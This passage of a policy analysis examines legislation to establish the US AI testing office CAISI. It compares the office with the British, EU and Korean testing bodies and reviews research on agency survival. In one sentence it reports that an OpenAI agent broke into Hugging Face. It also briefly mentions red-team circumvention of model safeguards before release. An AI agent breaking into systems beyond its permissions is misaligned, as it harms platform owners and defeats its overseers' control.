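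Funding was not a partisan dispute in the committee. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said CAISI's funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". He also wanted to authorise the office without endangering the bill's progress. A small figure could pass without opposition, and the sponsors planned to raise it later.

### Clauses that would bind harder

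A fixed term is the mildest way to protect a director. A new Secretary would know that Congress expects the director to stay, and dismissing one early would attract attention. But a term can offer little protection. Congress set a ten-year term for FBI directors, and Trump dismissed James Comey before he had served four years. A term may also leave a new administration with a director it distrusts, and officials could then send the important work elsewhere.

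Congress could go further and allow the director's dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes this risky but perhaps not impossible. That case concerned a presidentially appointed commissioner who enforces the law, whereas CAISI's director would be a lower-ranking official in an office with no power over companies. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld limits on dismissing a naval engineer whom the Navy Secretary had appointed, though today's Court might not follow that ruling. In practice, the rule would also protect bad directors. If a director handled a dangerous model carelessly, the Secretary would need evidence of neglect to dismiss them and might face months of litigation.

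A duty to publish evaluations would probably do more good than either. People denied information that a law entitles them to can often sue, while most people who object to official inaction cannot. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue over records they said election law entitled them to see. Outside researchers might therefore be able to enforce a publication requirement without help from Congress or the Justice Department.

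The case against it is also the strongest of the four. Detailed results could help attackers, and companies could stop volunteering their models if bad results always became public. An office that has to publish might avoid asking awkward questions. Congress could meet some of these objections by requiring only a delayed summary and by making the director explain any exception to the oversight committees. These rules would still have exposed the June pause, because the director would have had to give reasons for each missing report.

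Guaranteeing the office's funding for several years would protect it from hostile budget cuts. Congress did this for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided five years of funding at once. But appropriators dislike giving up their yearly control, and Obernolte's uncertainty about the right amount is a fair argument against fixing it so far ahead. Officials could also still change how guaranteed money is spent, as Lutnick's department did in August 2025 when it turned semiconductor grants into a government stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

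### The rival bills

| Bill | Sponsors | CAISI's role | Other contents | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte and others from both parties | Testing models for security risks | None | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Two senators from each party | Voluntary best practices | Testbeds, research prizes, standards with allies | Sent to committee, February 2026 |
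| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu | Measurement and research, including on safety | Whistleblowers, deepfakes, education | Text dated April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with others | Testing models and receiving outside audits | Three-year limit on state laws | Draft, June 2026, then split up |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) treats CAISI mainly as a standards office, with a mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It would give the office 17 functions, from examining safeguards against biological weapons to listing occupations that need AI training. A director could focus on the uncontroversial ones and still comply. Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the bill with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill keeps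 the office's 2025 name, so the House and Senate would also have to agree on a name.

Lieu's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would ensure that the office always has a head by putting NIST's director, or someone the director designates, in charge. CAISI has had roughly this arrangement since July, with Arvind Raman doing both jobs. Lieu's version is looser than Obernolte's in other ways. The office's activities "may" include evaluations, NIST would have to establish the office only if money is available, and the bill authorises $10 million for a single year. It would expire after six years.

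Lieu's bill does have one protection that Obernolte's draft lacks. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public could confidentially and anonymously report breaches of scientific integrity policy, such as an official altering a finding about a model. The clause would probably not cover a decision to publish nothing, which reportedly happened in June. The bill also includes "safety" among the office's purposes. Lutnick had removed that word from the office's name.

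The Great American AI Act was the most ambitious of the four. It would have required large developers to give outside auditors access to company materials, and the auditors to report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would have given the office its first compulsory source of information. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Those laws would probably have included California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) also describes the draft as a way to put existing federal programmes into law.

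### Why the bills moved or stalled

Democrats objected to the Great American AI Act's limit on state laws, while some Republicans thought its new rules would hold back innovation. Labour and civil society groups also criticised the plan, and one called stopping states from acting "a generational mistake". A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

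Its sponsors then separated the parts that people agreed on. The committee approved several of them in June, including the CAISI bill, and Trahan welcomed the approval in InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*. The CAISI bill did well because it costs little, imposes nothing on companies and leaves state laws alone, which is also why it would change so little.

The harder part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It aims to set a single national standard, so the argument over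 state laws continues. In August the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for rules on keeping models contained, after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Lieu's July bill would create a power closer to the one Lutnick used against Anthropic. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials would no longer have to describe a safety problem as an export, but the bill would also give another appointee a large discretionary power.

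The CAISI bill does not appear to have reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills waiting, most of them presumably among the ten that the Science Committee approved on 25 June. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that holds S. 3952, was working on a different AI safety bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted their talks.

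When its calendar is crowded, Congress usually passes other measures by attaching them to the defence bill, which it passes every year. Both ECRA and the National AI Initiative Act became law this way. In 2026, some senators tried to use the bill for AI again by adding an exemption from competition law for AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

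The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December, has nine divisions. They include whole bills on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, but none is devoted to AI. A clause on CAISI could still be in the last division, "Other Matters". Otherwise the CAISI bill would have to pass both houses on its own before this Congress ends in early January, which is very unlikely.

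Supporters of AI legislation organised only after the midterm elections. On 19 November the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can promote bills but cannot vote to advance them. It plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills and arrange briefings for members after serious AI incidents, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Obernolte, Trahan, Foushee and Lieu joined. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans.

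Democrats will control both houses from January. If the CAISI bill has to start again then, it should do well, since every Democrat who voted in committee supported it. A deal that trades state laws for federal rules will be harder, because it was Democrats who objected to limiting the states. The new majorities may also want to add a duty to publish or some protection for the director. But those clauses would restrict Trump's own officials, and he could veto any bill that includes them. He has less reason to object to the weaker version the committee approved in June.

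## Do testing bodies in other countries last longer?

Congress may write CAISI into law in 2027, and other governments have already tried testing bodies with and without a statute. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute, yet it has fared better than CAISI through a change of governing party. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, which is much broader than any AI bill Congress has advanced, but EU lawmakers have already postponed many of the Act's obligations. South Korea gave its institute a legal basis in December 2024, and the law has survived a change of president.

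### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in November 2023. Labour took power in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation" for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to do this, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said the planned bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers control less directly. Without that law, the institute is still part of a government department, and ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament.

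The British government has given its AI Security Institute more money. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, about eight times CAISI's allocation as reported in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three or four years, that would raise the annual budget by about half. The institute employs roughly 200 people, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*.

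The UK institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of CAISI's name. In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Jennings-Trace quotes the official assurance that the institute's work "won't change", which has largely proved true. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and whether people can keep control of them, and it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams working on the first question.

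Its leaders have changed too. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

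This turnover seems to have done less harm than CAISI's, partly because several of those who changed jobs stayed in or near the institute. Leung became its vice-chair. By June 2026 Oliver Ilott, an earlier director, was the senior civil servant for AI in the parent department and was briefing candidates for his old job. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now helps run the institute under a Labour government.

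The AI Security Institute also kept publishing. DSIT, the science department, reported in 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. One of the institute's studies found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists two blog posts on biological AI tools from the same day in October.

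In a letter on 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it. In June, officials in Washington had told CAISI to stop publishing much narrower findings.

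### Access without legal power

The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The request disrupted the institute's central work more seriously than any change of British prime minister had.

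A British statute might have solved only part of this problem. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would have given developers a legal reason to refuse the White House. But it would have made them choose between two governments, and American companies would have had strong reasons to side with their own.

The institute also cannot stop a release. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, and that the company released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before launch, so the exchange does not prove that it ignored the findings.

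In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to demand access to models or halt their release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also asks the government to protect the voluntary cooperation and supply of talent that the institute depends on. The committee wanted a law mainly to give the government power over companies, rather than to keep the institute open.

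### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, built the AI Office out of one of its existing units in 2024. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, had been an EU official since 1997 (Kroet, 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). New commissioners took office in December 2024, but Sioli stayed. IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, an official biography, calls her the office's director and mentions a strategy that the Commission adopted in October 2025, which suggests she still held the post then.

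The office had steady leadership but still found hiring difficult. It planned to open with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but about a year later it had just over 125. In 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had passed 140, with more than 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The news site Forkast gives a later total of about 165.

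The EU AI Office opened in June 2024 with two posts unfilled, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser among the key jobs affected by later hiring difficulties. The office attracted some strong researchers, including Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But it has well over 100 responsibilities under the Act, and its safety unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff.

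EU lawmakers also delayed parts of the Act after adopting it. Its requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to Forkast.

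The delay did not affect the part of the Act closest to CAISI's work, the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. Those duties began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine the developers was due to follow a year later. Postponing the other duties required new legislation, whereas Trump's Commerce Department abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule by announcement. The Act has therefore made European policy harder to reverse, but it did not give the office enough experts.

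### South Korea's institute

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, before it had a law on the subject. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, with 260 of its 300 members in favour, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the assembly had impeached the president, Yoon Suk Yeol.

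Summaries of South Korea's AI Basic Act differ on how firmly it protects the institute. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), says the law "establishes" the institute. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* says the law provides "legal grounds" for it, which could mean only that the government is allowed to run it. The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* also describes a basis for establishing the institute, so the weaker reading seems more likely.

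Lee Jae Myung, from the rival party, became president of South Korea in June 2025. At the end of that year the assembly amended the AI Basic Act for the first time, reorganising the presidential AI committee but leaving the disputed rules and penalties alone (Yoo, 2025). The change of president was a fairly easy test of whether the Act would last, because Lee's party had held the majority in the assembly that passed it. The science ministry has promised companies a year's grace before it imposes fines (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026), so officials will probably not use the Act's penalties before 2027. Korea is therefore better evidence that a law can survive than that it works.

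| Body | Legal basis | Political change since it opened | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | No statute of its own | Conservative to Labour, July 2024 | More money and staff, but a 17-day loss of access to new models |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act | New commissioners under the same president, December 2024 | Same head, slow hiring and later deadlines for some duties |
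| South Korean institute | Basis in the AI Basic Act | Conservative to Democratic president, June 2025 | Legal basis kept, with fines on hold |
| CAISI | No statute of its own | Democratic to Republican, January 2025 | Several heads, and a halt to reports on new American models |

### Explaining the differences

Neither CAISI nor the British institute has a statute, so the lack of one cannot explain why CAISI has been less stable. Funding explains some of the difference in output, but funding depends partly on political support. Ministers who wanted the British institute to shrink could cut its budget, just as Congress could cut CAISI's.

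Britain's hiring rules are a better candidate, and they do rest on a statute. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to hire civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions, at first for up to two years (Stuart, 2024). The institute asked for help in 2024 because leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let it fill certain kinds of role without a full competition if it gave candidates technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the institute's allowance. Other organisations have since received the same arrangement, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

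The institute also had flexibility on pay, advertising its chief research officer's job at up to £240,000 while the director, an equal co-leader, could earn at most £162,500. Merit rules also make it harder for a minister to drop a newly chosen director within days, as the Commerce Department did with Collin Burns at CAISI. But exceptions for fixed-term appointments build in turnover, and the three-year stay expected of a director is non-binding, according to the job advertisement.

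A new British government also replaces far fewer people. An American president fills about 4,000 posts, while a prime minister brings in ministers and roughly a hundred political advisers, and the civil servants below them stay. But a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law, so a statute would protect the British institute less than it would protect CAISI.

Cross-party agreement has certainly helped Britain's institute. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, Burnham credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset". But CAISI also has cross-party support in Congress. Britain's advantage was that the people running the government supported the institute, including those who could have closed or silenced it.

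National interest may have made that agreement easier. Most of the models that the British institute tests come from American companies, so a critical finding poses little political risk to British ministers and gives Britain some influence over a foreign industry. Google DeepMind is based in London but is American-owned. CAISI's recent reports on individual models have likewise concerned foreign developers, all of them Chinese. If this explanation is right, British-style hiring rules would improve CAISI's expertise without making the White House more willing to publish bad news about American models.

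Four bodies are too few to show which of these explanations matters most. Britain had more money, more flexible hiring, senior career staff and willing prime ministers all at once, so their effects cannot be measured separately. All four bodies are also about three years old or younger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar organisations, and any that quietly shrank would attract less attention than the British success. The comparison between Britain and the United States is evidence against the claim that a testing body needs its own statute to be stable. It is much weaker evidence on whether a statute would help CAISI, because no British prime minister has yet wanted to weaken the institute. Britain's next general election is due by August 2029.

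## What do studies of other agencies and orders show?

Political scientists have studied much larger samples than four testing bodies, including hundreds of agencies, thousands of executive orders and the job records of millions of federal employees. Their research suggests that statutes help agencies stay open. It is less informative on whether agencies keep their staff, output and independence, where CAISI and BIS have had most of their trouble.

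### How often agencies close

Federal agencies often close, despite the common claim that they never die. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) lists 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis gives it as 62%. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found very few closures, partly because its sample left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

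Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered an agency's risk of closing in a given year, comparing agencies that had reached the same age. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those the executive branch created. The risk was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

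These effects multiply, so halving a risk and then raising it by two-thirds leaves it about a sixth lower. On Lewis's estimates, an agency with a statute and a hostile president is slightly safer than one with a friendly president and no statute. From January 2025 CAISI had no statute, a president from the other party and a unified government. The opposing president and unified government together would have more than tripled its risk, but it stayed open. The divided government that begins in January 2027 should make closure less likely.

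Some of the advantage of statutes probably comes from political support rather than the law itself. An agency that can win a majority in Congress tends to start with more supporters, who would defend it even without a statute. Lewis also thinks such agencies find it easier to cultivate the committees that oversee and fund them.

Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it had only changed its name or moved intact to another department, so CAISI's two renamings would not count as closures. An agency that changed its name, location and function counted as closed, even if some staff and work carried on elsewhere. The data also leave out research bodies and offices too small for the government's official directory, so they would probably have excluded CAISI.

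One of Lewis's examples is close to CAISI's situation. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with forecasts of cotton prices and offended Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. Another example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Congress founded it by statute in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, though the statute is still in force.

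Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) also used funding to measure survival, for every domestic programme that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were more likely to be cut or ended when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted them. A statute did not protect a programme from later majorities that controlled its budget. The study covers spending, so it cannot detect a programme that kept its funding but changed its purpose.

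### Which executive orders last

Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders issued since 1937. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used the orders revoked up to 2013 to estimate what shortens an order's life. Orders were more likely to be revoked under a president of the opposing party, and less likely if they had been signed under divided government. Thrower attributes the second pattern to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress. Orders with a firm basis in statute also tended to last longer.

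These averages fit Biden's main AI order only loosely. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have helped it a little, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The averages are also sensitive to a single 1986 order, in which President Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in the data. The main effects weaken without that order.

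Revocation is an imperfect measure of whether a policy lasted. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had destroyed much of the equipment. An order can also stay in force for decades after people stop paying attention to it.

### Who leaves after an election

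*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examines whether career staff leave when a new president arrives. According to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, the study used records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president.

Most staff stayed, but senior people were more likely to leave agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. In some of those agencies, political factors raised departures from the senior civil service by an estimated 30.9% during a president's first three years. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of senior staff would normally leave in a year, about 13% would leave. Bolton and colleagues reason that senior employees value influence over policy as well as pay, and that they lose influence when appointees stop consulting them. There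 is also some evidence that junior executives stay longer when posts open above them, in the hope of promotion.

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data and found even less change in party membership. The party make-up of appointees swung with each president, while that of the civil service showed almost no political cycle. The two studies are compatible, because a few hundred senior departures hardly affect the average for a workforce of around two million.

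The losses of senior licensing staff at BIS are far outside this range. A change of president alone would not normally cause losses this large, which strengthens the suspicion that the bureau's management or the wider job cuts were responsible.

Piper and Lewis (2023) found that agencies with long vacancies in senior posts tended to perform worse, based largely on what federal executives reported. But a president may leave posts empty at agencies he already neglects, so the vacancies may be a symptom of that neglect rather than the cause of poor performance. CAISI's empty directorship is ambiguous in the same way.

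In 2007 Lewis compared programmes run by appointees with programmes run by career managers, using management scores from the White House budget office under George W. Bush. The career managers' programmes scored higher. Career managers had more experience in their bureaus and stayed longer, while appointees tended to have more formal education and more varied careers. The administration had little reason to mark down its own appointees, so the finding is fairly credible, though presidents may send appointees to the hardest programmes. The scores also cover only management quality, and a president who wants a change of direction may accept somewhat worse management to get it.

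### Telling a leader's effect from luck

When licensing slows down under a new head, the head may be the cause, or a slowdown may have been coming anyway. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test for this problem, which works on many leaders at once:

1. Take an outcome, such as economic growth, and calculate how much of its variation you can account for by knowing who was in charge. This share is called R², and it runs from 0 to 1.
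2. Shuffle the order in which each country's or agency's leaders served, keeping the length of each leader's stay the same.
3. Calculate R² again for the shuffled order.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often a false order fits the data better than the true one.

Suppose a licensing office has had two heads in three years. The average wait was 40 days and then 42 under the first head, and 62 under the second. Each head's average (41 and 62) is within a day of the actual wait in every year, and R² is 0.99. If the second head is instead assigned to year one and the first to years two and three, the averages become 40 for the second head and 52 for the first. The first head's average is then ten days off in both years, and R² falls to 0.32. The true order fits much better, which suggests that the heads differed.

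One office proves nothing, however, because there are only two possible orders and the true one would fit better half the time by luck. If the true order fit better in all of ten such offices, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,024.

It is important to keep each leader's years together because many outcomes drift up or down for years at a time, whoever is in charge. In Berry and Fowler's data on American cities, putting the mayors in a false order still "explained" 61% of the variation in employment on average. A simpler test would have attributed much of that variation to the mayors.

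| Leaders | Outcome | Variation due to differences between leaders | False orders that fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5.3% |
| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | None found | 50.6% |
| US governors | Federal aid to the state | 18% | 4.0% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 3.8% |
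| US governors | Employment | None found | 99.8% |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 42.9% |
| US mayors | Property crime | None found | 71.8% |

Governors seem to matter for things they control fairly directly, such as money, but not for the state's job market. Their effect hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, so governors of the same party must also differ from one another. Berry and Fowler found little sign that chief executives affect company performance, but clear effects for sports coaches. Miller's *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied the same technique to the chief judges of state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected how often the judges on their courts agreed.

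Leadership may matter even when the test finds no effect. Elections may screen out the worst candidates, leaving leaders who perform about equally well, and replacing one of them with a random person could still do harm. In simulations, the test also could not reliably detect small leader effects, those accounting for 5% of the variation. The results can also be biased if poor outcomes cause a leader's dismissal, although Berry and Fowler estimate that this bias is small in the cases they studied.

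Governors are probably the most useful comparison for AI policy. The evidence on them is a reason to look for an appointee's effect in outcomes close to the office, such as licences issued or reports published, before looking for it in the overall level of AI risk. BIS has had too few heads since ECRA passed in 2018 for anyone to run the test on it alone, but a comparison across many regulatory bureaus might be possible.

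### Why legislators tie later officials' hands

Politicians who create an agency know that their opponents will one day run it. Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that they therefore protect it while they have power, for example with detailed mandates or leaders whom a president cannot easily dismiss. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast put more weight on procedure. If Congress requires an agency to consult certain groups or publish its evidence, later officials will find it harder to depart from what was originally agreed, and Congress will find out if they try. This also gives the groups to whom legislators made promises more reason to believe them.

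Legislation reduces flexibility because limits that constrain a bad official also constrain a good one who sees that conditions have changed. This is a serious drawback in a field where the most capable models are replaced every few months. Moe pointed out that opponents usually help to write the law and ask for limits that make the agency weaker. The CAISI bill contains several such compromises, including a ban on rule-making and a requirement that companies consent before the office releases their information.

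The theory assumes that an agency's structure lasts. Lewis noted that if politicians can close agencies fairly easily, structure offers less protection than the theory implies, and he suggested that specific statutory wording, procedures or budget devices might work better. His later *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president do tend to last longer, but this leaves each new president with more agencies that are hard to manage.

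### Do the findings still apply?

Nearly all of this evidence predates 2025, and three developments since then have weakened the conditions behind it.

Bolton and colleagues found that new presidents barely affected the federal workforce as a whole across four transitions, but Trump's return in 2025 was different. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, said in late 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. The departures were roughly one in eight of the workforce, and most were voluntary, many under a scheme that paid people to resign.

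The cuts also included the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had written into law in 1998. By July 2025 the Trump administration had ended most of its programmes and moved the rest to the State Department, without an act of Congress closing the agency. One case does not overturn an average from 426 agencies, but it casts some doubt on Lewis's explanation for that average, which was that closing a statutory agency takes legislation.

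Trump has also tried to make career staff easier to dismiss. In October 2020 he ordered a new job category, Schedule F, for career staff whose work influences policy. They would lose most of their rights to notice and appeal. Biden revoked the order two days after taking office, and in April 2024 his personnel office issued a rule to make it harder to revive. Trump restored the category on his first day back in office, renamed Schedule Policy/Career, but his officials did not finish replacing Biden's rule until February 2026. The orders again lasted only until the other party took the White House, but Biden's rule delayed the change by about a year.

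The personnel office expected the new category to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce, which the president would choose in a further order. These are the senior policy jobs in which Bolton and colleagues had found the most turnover. Staff who write export rules or advise on AI testing could well qualify. Even without dismissals, people who can lose their jobs for disagreeing may disagree less, and turnover figures would not show that.

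*Trump v. Slaughter* changes the design theory most. Congress created many agencies after the 1935 precedent assuming they would have some independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling removed much of the protection that set those agencies apart in Lewis's follow-up, so his finding about their durability may no longer hold.

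The Court left other job protections unsettled. Its majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this reasoning could apply to officials whom department heads appoint. It could also affect job protection for ordinary civil servants, which rests largely on nineteenth-century rulings. The three dissenting justices asked what would happen to both groups and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

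Procedural rules, the tool that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast emphasised, have held up better in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies act. At agencies run by several members, Congress could also require a quorum, or a vote large enough to need someone from the minority party. These requirements would slow an agency down and could stop it from acting at all.

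## Should people worried about AI risk work on appointments or on laws?

Appointments can change policy within days, but a new official can lose the job just as quickly. A statute roughly halves an agency's risk of closing, but seldom gets through Congress. Some groups in Washington place technical experts in government or lobby for laws, while others build expertise or draft texts that could be useful under any president.

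### Placing people in government

A fellowship is a common way into government for technical experts without political connections. A non-profit recruits specialists, trains them in how government works and finds them a place in a congressional office, agency or think tank, usually for a year or two. Fellows are not appointees and have no legal power of their own, so they influence policy only through the people they advise.

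The argument for fellowships is that officials and legislators often decide questions about AI with nobody nearby who understands it. TechCongress, a non-profit that sends technologists to Congress, argues in *Meet the Fellows* that technology changes quickly while government moves slowly, and that the remedy is to have experts present when decisions are made. One expert can make a real difference in an office as small as CAISI.

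The other main programme is the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By December 2025, its third year, it had helped more than 150 people move into emerging technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The total includes people in biotechnology and other fields as well as AI. Former fellows have worked at the Commerce Department, which contains NIST and BIS, and for the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026).

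By the same month, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows in Congress, and 35 of them had become full-time congressional staff (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). Its 2026 group has 15 members, fewer than the 20 it had hoped for. They work on subjects including AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, and fellows typically write memos, do research and help prepare hearings.

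Job placement figures show that fellows stay in policy work, but they are weak evidence that policy changed. Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. People who apply for a policy fellowship usually want such a career already, so some would have found one anyway. TechCongress' share is 27%, but that figure counts only jobs in Congress. TechCongress (2025) credits that year's 14 fellows with supporting legislation on subjects such as generative AI, though "supporting" a bill can mean anything from drafting it to arranging a meeting.

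### Expertise that outlasts a post

A third strategy is to become very good at something the government will need under any president, such as testing models or tracing smuggled chips. Someone with those skills can move between an agency, a committee and a think tank as administrations change. Most career staff stay in their posts after an election, so one well-placed civil servant may advise several appointees in turn.

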